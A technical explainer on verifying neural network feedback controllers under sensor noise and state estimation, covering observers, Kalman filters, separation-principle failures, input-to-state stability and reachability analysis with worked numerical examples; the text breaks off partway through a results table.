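# Sensor noise, state estimators and output-feedback verification of learned controllers

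## What does a controller see, and what do most safety proofs assume?

A feedback controller reads sensors, compares the readings with what a machine should be doing, and issues a correcting command, many times a second. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all work this way. For most of the subject's history, engineers wrote the rule from reading to command by hand. Now they often train a neural network to learn it, because a network can handle machines too nonlinear for a simple formula and can use inputs such as camera images. But nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in situations its training data missed. Researchers therefore try to prove, using a mathematical model of the machine, that it will never enter a dangerous state under the trained network's control.

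Most safety proofs assume that the network receives the machine's exact state. Deployed controllers instead rely on sensors, which are noisy and usually don't measure the whole state, and on software that estimates the rest.

### The loop

Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines how it will move; for a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. Time runs in steps, and the plant model gives the next state x⁺ from the current state and the control input u:

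x⁺ = f(x, u)

Sensors produce a measurement y, which is some function h of the state plus noise ν:

y = h(x) + ν

The function h often omits some variables. If a sensor reports only position, for example, the software has to work out the speed. An estimator uses the measurements to compute x̂, a best guess at the whole state. The controller π, here a neural network, maps x̂ to a command. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or steering rack, carries out the command, and the plant moves.

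*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also includes a disturbance w inside f in its general model, to represent gusts, slopes and model errors. The disturbance w acts directly on the plant, while the noise ν corrupts only the measurements the controller receives.

A state-feedback proof analyses the loop with

u = π(x)

while the deployed loop runs

u = π(x̂) = π(x + e), where e = x̂ − x is the estimation error.

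Whether a design counts as state feedback or output feedback depends on what it measures. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of control designs, classifies a control law as output feedback if it uses only the measured output y, whether directly, through internal memory, or through an estimate of the state. A design that measures the full state is still state feedback, even if it adds an observer to estimate disturbances.

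### Observers and Kalman filters

The full state is "often not accessible" in practice, as *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) puts it, and the usual remedy is an observer. An observer runs a copy of the plant model alongside the real plant and nudges the copy whenever its predicted measurement disagrees with the actual one:

x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + L(y − h(x̂))

The bracket is the surprise, the part of the measurement that the copy failed to predict. The matrix L, called the Luenberger gain when the designer fixes it in advance, sets how strongly each surprise moves each entry of the estimate. For a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu with y = Cx + ν, subtracting the plant from the observer gives the motion of the error:

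e⁺ = (A − LC)e + Lν

A well-chosen gain L makes A − LC shrink old errors quickly, but L also multiplies the noise, so an observer that reacts fast passes more sensor noise into the estimate. If the pair (A, C) is observable, meaning that a run of measurements determines the state, the designer can make the old errors die out as fast as desired, but the noise term remains.

The Kalman filter is an observer that recomputes L at every step from a statistical model. It takes the disturbance w and the noise ν to be random with zero mean and known covariances Q and R, where a covariance is a matrix that records how widely a set of quantities scatters and how they scatter together. Besides the estimate, the filter carries a covariance P for its own error. Each cycle begins with a prediction from the model alone:

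x̂⁻ = Ax̂ + Bu

P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

The superscript minus marks values from before the new measurement arrives. The uncertainty changes as the dynamics stretch or shrink it, and Q adds to it because the disturbance has had another step to act. Then comes the correction:

L = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + L(y − Cx̂⁻)

P = (I − LC)P⁻

The gain depends on the model's uncertainty relative to the sensor's. Suppose the sensor reads a single variable directly, so C = 1, and the predicted variance is P⁻ = 4. If the sensor's variance is R = 1, the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the filter moves the estimate four fifths of the way to the measurement and its variance drops to 0.8. With a poor sensor, R = 16, the gain is 0.2 and the variance drops only to 3.2. In the linear filter, the gain and P follow entirely from A, C, Q and R, not from the measurements. P therefore describes the typical spread of the error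 if the noise model is right, but it does not bound the error.

An estimator can also be a neural network that estimates position from a camera image. Such a network may have no plant model and no memory, and its errors may not resemble random noise. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists three sources of error for such systems: sensor noise, mistakes the network learned, and changes in the surroundings, such as a tunnel that blocks a GPS signal.

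### Four kinds of proof

The most direct way to prove a loop safe is to compute which states it can reach. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines a forward reachable set as one that contains every state the closed loop could enter in some time interval. The computation starts from a box of initial states. It bounds the network's output over the box, applies f to the box and the range of possible commands, and encloses the result in a new set, from which the next step starts. If no set up to the time horizon touches the unsafe region, the loop is safe for that long.

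The hard part is the network, and the standard tool for it is bound propagation. Its crudest form carries a lowest and a highest value for each neuron through the layers. A tighter form carries linear functions of the input, so that for every x in the box

W₁x + b₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, attribute the slack to nonlinear neurons. Affine layers, which only multiply and add, introduce none. A common nonlinear neuron, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z). If its input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the best straight line above it is (2/3)(z + 1), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. The verifier has to allow for every output between the upper and lower lines. When the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box, or treats a neuron's two branches as separate cases, and tries again. The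 result is sound but conservative. Everett points out that feedback makes the conservatism worse, since slack in one step's output widens the next step's input.

Lyapunov functions avoid tracking sets through time. One looks for an energy-like function V(x) that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step of the closed loop:

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than the target

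If V(x) always decreases and cannot go below zero, the loop must settle. For most nonlinear plants V decreases only near the target, so the proof also needs a level c such that V decreases everywhere in the bounded set {V(x) ≤ c}. That set is invariant and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the target, so it is part of the region of attraction, though seldom all of it.

Where a Lyapunov function is about arriving, a barrier function is about never leaving. It is a function b(x) that is nonnegative exactly on the set to be kept. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time condition

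b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. With α(r) = 0.1r, for example, b may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so it can creep towards zero but cannot go negative. The condition also works while the machine is running. A safety filter takes the command that a learned controller proposes and, if that command would break the inequality, substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it.

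Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a failure set to find the states that lead to it. Let l(x) be the signed distance to the failure set, negative inside it. The value function gives the smallest l along the trajectory from each starting state within the time horizon. States with a value of zero or less lead to failure, and together they form the backward reachable tube. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) defines the tube this way for a fixed controller. If there are disturbances, the value is the worst case over all of them. Solving the resulting differential equation on a grid over the state space closely approximates the true unsafe set even for complicated dynamics, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

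The textbook form of each proof assumes that the controller receives the true state x. The Lyapunov condition contains π(x), and a safety filter has to evaluate b at x. Lin and colleagues state that the standard formulation of Hamilton-Jacobi analysis assumes perfect state information, and that relaxing this assumption changes the underlying game between controller and disturbance.

### What the 2026 tools verify

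The ARCH-COMP competition on neural network control systems is a good place to check what current verifiers assume, because the tool builders agree on the problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth round, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted twelve benchmarks. The report defines the systems in continuous time as ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)), where ẋ is the rate of change of the plant state x, and u is the output of a feedforward network that takes x as its input.

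None of the twelve benchmarks contains measurement noise. Nearly all of the uncertainty is in the starting state. In the adaptive cruise control problem, for example, the lead car begins somewhere between positions 90 and 110. The tool must cover every possible starting state, but for each one the network receives exact values from then on. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark adds a pilot who may choose among several accelerations. The unicycle benchmark, a simple car model, has an error term w of at most 10⁻⁴, but this is not sensor noise. It is in the equation for the speed, ẋ₄ = u₁ + w, so it acts on the plant after the network has computed its command. Even if w stayed at its maximum for the full 10 seconds with nothing correcting it, it would change the speed by only 0.001, compared with an initial speed of about 1.5.

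Three other entries come closer to the question of what the controller reads.

- In the cruise control benchmark the network receives its own car's speed, the gap, the relative speed and two constants. It does not receive either car's acceleration, though both belong to the state. Strictly speaking this is an output-feedback loop, with ν = 0.
- The navigation benchmark has two networks, and the training of the "robust" one used sets of possible states in place of single points. That made it much easier to verify: CORA needed 2.3 seconds for it and 412 for the standard network. But the sets appear only in training. In the loop under verification both networks read the exact state.
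- On the single pendulum three tools proved the specification and immrax refuted it. The benchmark has the network sample the state every 0.05 seconds and hold its command in between, whereas immrax models a network that reads the state continuously.

The pendulum result shows that a verdict can change depending on how the model connects the plant and controller, though it doesn't involve noise. For future rounds, Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more challenging specifications, but not measurement noise.

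The same assumption appears outside the competition. The verifier that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026 computes the next state as x + (F(x) + Bu(x) + ε)δ, where δ is the time step. The perturbation ε enters the dynamics, but the network u still receives x itself. Schoellig and colleagues, reviewing ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control, observe that many problems in the field assume state measurements, and their own tutorial also concentrates on state feedback. Everett had already listed sensor noise and imperfect state estimates among the uncertainties at the network's input in 2021. Exceptions include Lin and colleagues' method and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which builds barrier conditions for systems where only an estimate of the state is available.

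The computation required is probably part of the explanation. Chakraborty and Bansal solve a problem with three state variables on a grid of 101 points per axis, or about a million points. An estimator with memory adds its own internal variables, and three more axes at the same resolution would increase the grid to about 10¹² points.

### The taxiing benchmark

Work on estimated states repeatedly uses the example of a light aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. The example goes back to TaxiNet, a network that a Boeing team supplied to researchers at Berkeley. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes the setup. The network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's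 nose and the centreline). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets up the taxiing problem in the form that most later work follows. A simulated Cessna 208B taxis at 5 m/s along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, takes one picture per second, and fails if it strays more than 10 m from the centreline. The network receives each picture shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations, under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

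Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wrote the problem in a form that suits proof. The state is the cross-track position p and the heading error θ, with

p⁺ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ⁺ = θ + (v/d)Δt tan φ

where Δt is the time step, v = 5 m/s is the speed, d = 5 m is the distance between front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The controller is proportional, meaning that it steers against each estimated error in proportion to its size:

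φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The gains make sense with p̂ in metres and the angles in degrees. Lin and colleagues work in radians, which is why their first gain is −0.013 and not −0.74. Both they and Chakraborty and Bansal use continuous time and add a third state variable, the distance along the runway. That distance has no effect on the steering law, but it changes what the camera sees and therefore how well the network estimates. (Chakraborty and Bansal print the sine and cosine in the equations of motion the other way round, which looks like a slip, since an aircraft perfectly aligned with the runway would then drift sideways at full speed.)

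With a perfect network, the estimate would equal the true state, as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) states, and the taxiing loop would reduce to u = π(x). Suppose instead that the network gets the position right but always reports the heading 5° too high. The aircraft stops turning only when φ = 0 and runs parallel to the centreline only when θ = 0, so under the control law it settles where −0.74p − 0.44 × 5 = 0, at p ≈ −3 m. This is well within the runway but twice as far from the centreline as Boeing's requirement allowed.

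## Why does a proof about the true state not carry over to the estimate?

A constant 5° error in the heading estimate moved the taxiing aircraft 3 m off the centreline. How far an error moves a plant depends on the controller, and a state-feedback proof does not measure that dependence. A plant with one state variable is enough to show it:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −k·x̂

Left alone, x grows by a fifth at every step. The controller has to keep it in the safe set |x| ≤ 1. There is no filter yet, only an estimate x̂ = x + e that is wrong by e. Substituting the estimate into the plant gives

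x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x − ke

When e = 0, the closed loop multiplies x by 0.7 at every step with k = 0.5 and by −0.7 with k = 1.9. The second controller makes x change sign at each step, but |x| shrinks at the same rate in both loops. V(x) = |x| is therefore a Lyapunov function for both, and verification that assumes the true state gives no reason to prefer either controller.

Now suppose the size of the error is at most E = 0.2. In the worst case the two terms on the right have the same sign, so |x⁺| = 0.7|x| + kE. Starting from rest, |x| after n steps can be as large as kE(1 − 0.7ⁿ)/0.3, which approaches kE/0.3. That limit is 0.333 for k = 0.5 and 1.267 for k = 1.9. With k = 1.9, the worst-case values of |x| are 0.38, 0.65, 0.83, 0.96 and 1.05, so the plant leaves the safe set at the fifth step. The set |x| ≤ 1 stays invariant only if a plant at its edge cannot leave it, which requires 0.7 + kE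 ≤ 1, or E ≤ 0.3/k.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on x per step without error | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Limit on the size of x from rest, error up to 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.267 |
| Largest error that keeps the safe set invariant | 0.6 | 0.158 |
| Distance from zero at rest under a constant error of 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.224 |
| Spread of x under independent random errors, relative to theirs | 0.70 | 2.66 |

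The fourth row shows the opposite. The aggressive controller performs better with a constant bias and badly when the error changes sign at every step. So a bound on the size of the error doesn't determine how much harm the error does. A proof that uses only the bound has to allow for the alternating error, even if the real sensor never produces it.

For a general controller the slope of π takes the place of k. Let γ be the controller's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Let M be the same ratio for the plant's response to its command. Then

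|f(x, π(x + e)) − f(x, π(x))| ≤ Mγ|e|

If the true-state loop shrinks |x| by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, the loop with estimation errors obeys |x⁺| ≤ ρ|x| + MγE and ends up within MγE/(1 − ρ) of the target. The state-feedback proof establishes ρ but does not bound γ. A ReLU network always has a finite γ, but ordinary training does nothing to keep it small.

Lyapunov proofs have a similar margin. Suppose V falls by at least δ(x) in one step from x, and changes by at most N per unit of distance. V still decreases despite the error wherever NMγ|e| < δ(x). But δ(x) goes to zero as x approaches the target, so an error that does not also go to zero always invalidates the proof near the target. The proof can still show only that the plant reaches some neighbourhood of the target and stays in it.

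### Linear plants and the separation principle

For linear plants there is a classical result that seems to make the problem go away. Take x⁺ = Ax + Bu with the observer from the previous section and the controller u = −Kx̂ = −K(x + e). Leaving out the noise, the state and the error evolve together as

```
⎡x⁺⎤   ⎡A − BK     −BK  ⎤ ⎡x⎤
⎣e⁺⎦ = ⎣   0      A − LC⎦ ⎣e⎦
```

The zero in the lower left corner means that neither the state nor the command affects the error. Their effects cancel because the observer's copy of the plant receives the same command as the plant and responds in the same way. The eigenvalues of a block-triangular matrix are those of its diagonal blocks, so the joint loop has the eigenvalues of A − BK, which the controller sets, and those of A − LC, which the observer sets. If both blocks are stable, the joint loop is too. This result is called the separation principle.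 It lets engineers design K as if the state were known and L without knowing K, and the combination will converge.

A loop with stable eigenvalues may still leave the safe set before it converges, because eigenvalues describe long-run behavior and a safety specification covers every step. The block −BK feeds every estimation error into the plant. In the scalar example, if the plant starts at its target, x = 0, with an estimate that is 1 too low and an error that halves at every step, the state eventually converges to zero for both k = 0.5 and k = 1.9. Before that, it peaks at 0.6 with k = 0.5 and jumps to 1.9 in the first step with k = 1.9.

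The separation principle also assumes that the observer's model is exact. The standard design in optimal control, the LQG regulator, combines a Kalman filter with the gain K that minimises a quadratic cost. When the controller uses the true state, this gain guarantees that the loop stays stable as long as the actuator responds with at least half its nominal strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such guarantee holds when the controller uses the Kalman filter's estimate instead.

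Doyle's counterexample is an unstable plant with two state variables and one sensor. An unknown factor m multiplies the command on its way to the plant, while the filter is still designed for m = 1. The lower left block of the matrix, which is zero when m = 1, becomes (m − 1)BK, so the state and the error drive each other. Doyle's formulas depend on two design numbers, the weight on the state in the cost and the intensity of the disturbance. With both set to 60, the loop is unstable unless m lies between 0.92 and 1.01, so an actuator 2% stronger than its data sheet specifies would destabilise it. The same gain acting on the true state tolerates any m above 0.2. Raising the two design numbers can make the tolerance of the loop with the filter arbitrarily small. Doyle added that stable plants can show the same fragility, and that designers have to test the margin of each design.

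A learned controller has this problem whenever its estimator contains a plant model. A robustness proof that only varies the plant in the state-feedback loop is not enough, because it leaves out the estimation errors caused by a mismatch between the plant and the estimator's model.

### When a vanishing error sends the state to infinity

In nonlinear plants even the stability half of the separation principle can fail. The zero block is often the first thing to go. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle* studies bilinear plants, whose equations contain products of state and input, and *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle* (2025) notes that there the choice of inputs changes how well a Kalman filter performs. But the trouble does not depend on losing that block. Consider

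ẋ = −x + x²(u − θ), θ̇ = −θ

where the sensor reads x, and θ is an unmeasured push that dies out by itself. If the controller knew θ, it could set u = θ and cancel the push, leaving ẋ = −x, which decays from every starting point. The controller actually has an estimate θ̂ and sets u = θ̂. An observer that copies the second equation has an error e = θ̂ − θ that decays as e₀·exp(−t), whatever the plant does. The state then follows

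ẋ = −x + e₀·exp(−t)·x²

Substituting z = 1/x turns this into the linear equation ż = z − e₀·exp(−t), whose solution is

1/x(t) = (1/x₀ − e₀/2)·exp(t) + (e₀/2)·exp(−t)

If x₀e₀ is below 2, the first bracket has the sign of x₀, the right side grows without limit, and x goes to zero. If x₀e₀ exceeds 2, the right side reaches zero at time ½·ln(x₀e₀/(x₀e₀ − 2)), and x becomes infinite. With x₀ = 3 and e₀ = 1 this takes 0.55 seconds, and the error has shrunk only to 0.58 by then. The observer is converging as designed, but x² amplifies the remaining error faster than the error decays.

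A safety proof usually concerns a bounded set of starting states. On such a set, a small enough initial error prevents the explosion, but x can still make a large excursion before it converges. With x₀ = 10 and e₀ = 0.19, the product x₀e₀ is 1.9 and the loop converges, but x first climbs to about 23.

The example goes back to Kokotović in 1992. *A unifying point of view on output feedback designs* (Andrieu and Praly, 2009) gives it with an extra x² in the equation for θ, which changes neither the error nor the escape. The paper also shows that adding the term −2x⁵ to the observer for that version makes the function x⁴ + θ² + e² decrease along every trajectory. The added term makes θ̂ a worse estimate of θ, but it exactly cancels the term through which the error would otherwise affect x. So output feedback can control this plant, provided that the observer's designer knows how the controller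 will use the estimate.

For other plants, no repair exists. *Global stabilization by output feedback* (Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa, 1994) gives examples of plants that no output-feedback controller can stabilise from every starting state, even though some state-feedback controller can and the measurements completely determine the state. This is mainly because an unmeasured variable can grow to infinity without the measurement showing it in time. Andrieu and Praly report one such plant, ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₂³ + u, with only x₁ measured. An output-feedback controller can stabilise it if the designer knows a bounded set that contains the starting state.

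One might blame the fast-growing terms x² and x³. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, found that milder plants can fail too. Their discrete-time example is

x₁⁺ = h(x₁x₂)·x₁, x₂⁺ = d

where h is continuous, never exceeds 2 in size, and has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. Without the disturbance d, every trajectory is at zero after two steps. Now start with x₁x₂ = 1 and let d halve x₂ at every step. The product stays at 1, so h stays at 2, and x₁ doubles forever. By starting with a large x₁, one can make the disturbance as small as one likes. Here the slope of the dynamics grows without limit as x₁ grows. If the plant and controller together have a single finite Lipschitz constant over the whole state space, and the loop converges exponentially, a decaying additive disturbance cannot do this. A ReLU network meets that condition, but many plants do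 not, including any with products of state variables in their equations.

### Input-to-state stability

The property that a state-feedback proof would need to have in order to carry over is called input-to-state stability with respect to measurement error. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, define it by two inequalities that must hold for every starting state and every bounded error:

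sup |x(t)| ≤ max{σ₁(|x₀|), σ₂(sup |e(t)|)}

limsup |x(t)| ≤ σ₃(limsup |e(t)|)

Each σ is a continuous function that is zero at zero and increases without limit. The first inequality bounds the whole trajectory by the starting state and the largest error. The second bounds the long-run state by the long-run error alone, so if the error dies out, the state goes to its target. Both scalar loops have the property, with σ₃(r) = 1.67r for k = 0.5 and σ₃(r) = 6.33r for k = 1.9. The finite-escape loop lacks it, since a constant error e sends any x₀ above 1/e to infinity.

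Can a designer always get this property by choosing a better controller? Freeman showed in 1995 that the answer is no, at least for continuous controllers without memory. His plant has two state variables and looks harmless in the right coordinates η:

η̇₁ = −η₁, η̇₂ = |η|²η₂ + u

The command u = −(1 + |η|²)η₂ makes both decay. But the sensor reports x, and the controller has to compute η by rotating x through |x|² radians. At a distance of 100 from the origin, a radial error of 0.016 changes that angle by half a turn. The controller then gets the wrong sign for η₂ and pushes the state outwards at full strength. The error needed to do this shrinks as the state moves farther out. Freeman proved that under any continuous, memoryless feedback on his plant, arbitrarily small errors can drive the state to infinity in finite time. Sanfelice and Teel avoided this problem with a controller that has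 memory. It tries one sign of command and switches to the other when the measured size of the state has doubled since the last switch.

A weaker property holds without any special design. Sanfelice and Teel point out that if f and the controller are continuous and the true-state loop is stable, then for each bounded set of starting states, trajectories stay bounded as long as the error is below some positive level. Neural networks with ordinary activations are continuous, so this covers most learned controllers. But the argument doesn't give a value for that error level, so a verifier can't compare it with the sensor's data sheet.

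A controller's robustness to an error depends on where the error enters the loop. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* constructs controllers that make a broad class of plants input-to-state stable with respect to errors added to the command. The same controllers are robust to errors in the sensor reading only if those errors are sufficiently small. An error in the command reaches the plant unchanged, while an error in the reading is first scaled by the controller's slope.

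That slope can be infinite, for example when a robot must go left or right around an obstacle between it and its goal. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* explains why no continuous controller can bring the robot to the goal from every starting point. The decision must flip at some line, and near that line a tiny error flips it back and forth. A trained network can only imitate the jump with a very steep slope, meaning a large γ. Sontag proves that a discontinuous controller can still tolerate errors if it holds each command long enough for the plant to move so far that the next noisy reading doesn't undo the decision. The tolerable error is proportional to the shortest holding time, so sampling the sensor faster makes such a controller less tolerant of error.

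For some plants, designers can build the property in from the start. *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization with respect to measurement errors* (2023) does so for plants with polynomial dynamics, computing the controller and a matching Lyapunov function from noisy experimental data. The whole approach is conservative because it treats e as an arbitrary outside signal, although an observer's error follows its own dynamics and often decays. Praly and Arcak (2004) developed a stability result that avoids this, and used it to stabilise a plant that existing output-feedback designs could not handle.

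### Fast observers and saturated commands

In the finite-escape example, a faster observer, whose error decays as e₀·exp(−at), raises the escape threshold from x₀e₀ = 2 to x₀e₀ = 1 + a. High-gain observers apply this idea systematically. For a plant whose position x₁ is measured but whose speed x₂ is not, the observer in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control* (Khalil and Praly, 2013) corrects the position estimate with gain α₁/ε and the speed estimate with gain α₂/ε², where α₁ and α₂ are fixed and ε is small. The error then decays on a time scale of ε.

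Peaking undoes the benefit of a faster observer. The observer estimates speed from changes in position, so an initial position error looks like very fast movement and briefly produces an error of order 1/ε in the speed estimate. If the initial error in the finite-escape example is c·a, growing in proportion to a, instead of a fixed e₀, the threshold becomes x₀c = 1 + 1/a, and making the observer faster gains nothing.

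Khalil and Praly show the effect on a linear plant, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, with u = −2x̂₁ − 2x̂₂. The plant starts at position 1 with zero speed, and the observer, which is faster for smaller ε, starts with both estimates at zero. At ε = 0.01, the speed estimate briefly reaches about 50 and the command about −100. The spike lasts only a few hundredths of a second, but its height is proportional to 1/ε and its width to ε, so it drives the true speed to about −2 however fast the observer is. The separation principle holds for every ε, but the trajectories do not approach those of the true-state loop as ε shrinks.

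Khalil and Praly fix this by capping the command at ±4, a level that the true-state controller never needs in the region of interest. During the spike, the plant then receives at most 4 units of command for a time that shrinks with ε, so it hardly moves, and the estimate is good by the time the command leaves its limit. With the cap, the trajectories approach those of the true-state loop as ε goes to zero. This gives a restricted separation principle for nonlinear plants. For any bounded set of starting states inside the region of attraction, a small enough ε makes the output-feedback loop converge from all of them, provided the state is a function of the output, the input and finitely many of their derivatives.

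Lesser and Abate (2016), in *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems*, turned this recovery into a verification method. They wanted an explicit distance between the true-state trajectory x̄(t) and the output-feedback trajectory x(t), for a given ε and not only in the limit. With a stabilising controller and a time horizon T, their bound after the initial transient has the form

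|x(t) − x̄(t)| ≤ [C·ln(E₀²/ε²ⁿ) + (T − T_ε)Mγ]·ε

Here n is the number of state variables, E₀ bounds the initial estimation error, T_ε is the length of the transient, M is the plant's largest response to the command, γ is again the controller's Lipschitz constant, and C collects constants of the plant and the observer. The first term accounts for the transient, when the command may be saturated and wrong. The second accounts for the small estimation error that remains, which affects the command through the controller's slope for the rest of the run. Without a stabilising controller, a similar bound holds but grows exponentially with the horizon.

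Let ξ be the bound on the distance between the real trajectory and the one in the true-state proof. The verifier shrinks the safe set by ξ on all sides and runs an ordinary true-state analysis on the smaller set. Every starting state that passes is safe for the output-feedback loop with the original safe set, because a deviation of at most ξ cannot take the trajectory outside it. This avoids analysing the plant and observer as a joint state with twice as many variables.

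Lesser and Abate tried it on the same position-and-speed plant, with position limited to ±4, speed to ±3 and the command to ±1. At ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.1768, which removes about a tenth of the constraint box's area. At ε = 0.001, the margin is 0.022, which removes just over 1%. So for this plant, the true-state proof overstates safety only slightly.

The conditions are strict, however. The plant must have one input, one output and a form in which feedback can cancel all its nonlinearities. The model must be exact. The plant's state must start strictly inside the safe set, and the estimate must also start in the set. The example uses a linear controller, but the bound depends on little about the controller beyond γ, so a saturated network with a known Lipschitz constant might also work. The most important condition for deployed systems is that the sensor has no noise. Lesser and Abate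 concede that the estimate no longer converges to the state when the output is noisy, though it may still be possible to bound the distance between them.

Noise is also what stops a designer from making ε as small as the proof would like. An observer that recovers speed from position is in effect differentiating its input, and differentiation magnifies rapid fluctuations. If the noise never exceeds μ, Khalil and Praly bound the long-run error by

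c₁ε + c₂μ/ε

for some constants c₁ and c₂ that depend on the loop. The first term favours a fast observer and the second a slow one. The sum is smallest at ε = √(c₂μ/c₁), where it equals 2√(c₁c₂μ). With both constants equal to 1 and μ = 0.01, the best choice is ε = 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, twenty times the noise. Lowering ε to 0.01, the value in Lesser and Abate's example, would raise it to 1.01. Because of the square root, halving the best achievable bound takes a sensor four times as good. Plants with more unmeasured derivatives fare worse, since each further derivative multiplies the noise by another factor of 1/ε.

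Some designers vary ε during the run, starting small to get through the transient quickly and then raising it so that less noise enters the estimate. Khalil and Praly caution that this needs bounds on the noise and the plant's nonlinearities. If ε grows too large for the plant, the estimate can become unstable and produce bursts of error long after the start.

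## How is measurement noise put into a reachability computation?

Lesser and Abate's margin covers an observer's start-up transient but assumes a sensor without noise. Forward reachability can include the noise directly, provided that the network reads the measurement itself. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, worked out how to do this for plants of the form

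x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c + w, y = Cx + ν, u = π(y)

where c is a known input such as gravity. The disturbance w and the noise ν may have any distribution, as long as each entry stays between known limits, so that ν_lo ≤ ν ≤ ν_hi. A Gaussian distribution has no such limits. Anyone who models a sensor that way has to cut the distribution off somewhere, and the proof then covers only runs in which no sample falls beyond the cut.

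### One step, from box to box

Suppose the state lies somewhere in a box with centre m and half-widths r. The method first works out which measurements the network could receive. If the sensor reads every state variable, so that C = I, they fill a box with

centre m + (ν_lo + ν_hi)/2 and half-widths r + (ν_hi − ν_lo)/2

When C is the identity, adding the noise shifts the box of states by the midpoint of the noise range and extends it on each side by half the range's width. For any other C, the box must be mapped through C before the noise is added.

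Next, a bound propagation algorithm called CROWN computes two linear functions that enclose the network's output everywhere in the enlarged box:

Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α

The next set of states will again be a box, or a polytope with more faces. To place a face that points in direction a, the method needs an upper limit on a·x⁺, the distance the next state can reach in that direction. The command contributes a·Bu. If an entry of aB is positive, a larger value of that command pushes the state towards the face, so the method uses the upper bound for it. If the entry is negative, it uses the lower bound. This gives one linear function Υy + Γ for each face. Substituting y = Cx + ν then yields

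a·x⁺ ≤ a(A + BΥC)x + aBΥν + aBΓ + a(c + w)

Because the right side is linear, the method can find the worst state, the worst noise and the worst disturbance separately and add the results. The worst noise is ν_hi where the entry of aBΥ is positive and ν_lo where it is negative. The paper's printed formula picks the worst disturbance by the sign of aB, which appears to be a mistake, since w is multiplied by a alone. When the states form a box, the worst state also has a closed-form formula. Using it instead of a linear-programming solver cut the computation for a quadrotor from 2.4 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

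Doing this for every face gives a set containing every state the loop could enter under any allowed noise. The next step starts from that set, and the noise may again take any value in its range.

Noise enlarges the computed reachable set by adding the term aBΥν, in which the controller's slope multiplies the noise, and by widening the input box, which loosens the bounds on the network. For example, a ReLU is exactly linear when its input lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Noise of up to 0.2 widens that range to between −0.1 and 0.7, where the tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU is 0.0875 too high at zero.

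### Keeping the command tied to the state

The basic reachability computation in the first section lets the command take any value in the network's output range, whatever the state. This is sound, but the scalar loop shows how conservative it is. Suppose k = 1.9, the starting set is |x| ≤ 0.5, and the controller reads y = x + ν directly, so the estimation error e is just the noise, at most 0.2.

The controller's input lies within ±0.7, so its command lies within ±1.33. Treating the command as a free interval gives

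|x⁺| ≤ 1.2 × 0.5 + 1.33 = 1.93

Keeping the link means adding the coefficients of x before taking the worst case:

|x⁺| = |(1.2 − 1.9)x − 1.9e| ≤ 0.7 × 0.5 + 1.9 × 0.2 = 0.73

The noise contributes 0.38 to both results. The remaining difference comes from pairing a plant at x = 0.5 with the command for a reading of −0.7, which cannot occur because it would require a measurement error of −1.2, six times the limit.

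Over the first three steps, the free-interval radius grows from 1.93 to 6.4 to 20, while the linked radius grows from 0.73 to 0.89 to 1.004. The linked values are exact for this loop, so some noise sequence can push the plant just outside the safe set |x| ≤ 1 at the third step. The free-interval method would reject the loop even with a perfect sensor, because it multiplies the radius by 3.1 at every step, although the true factor is 0.7.

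Everett and colleagues measured the same effect without noise on a double integrator (a plant with a position and a speed) controlled by a small ReLU network. Their error score is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus one.

| Method | Command tied to state | Pieces of starting set | Time (s) | Error |
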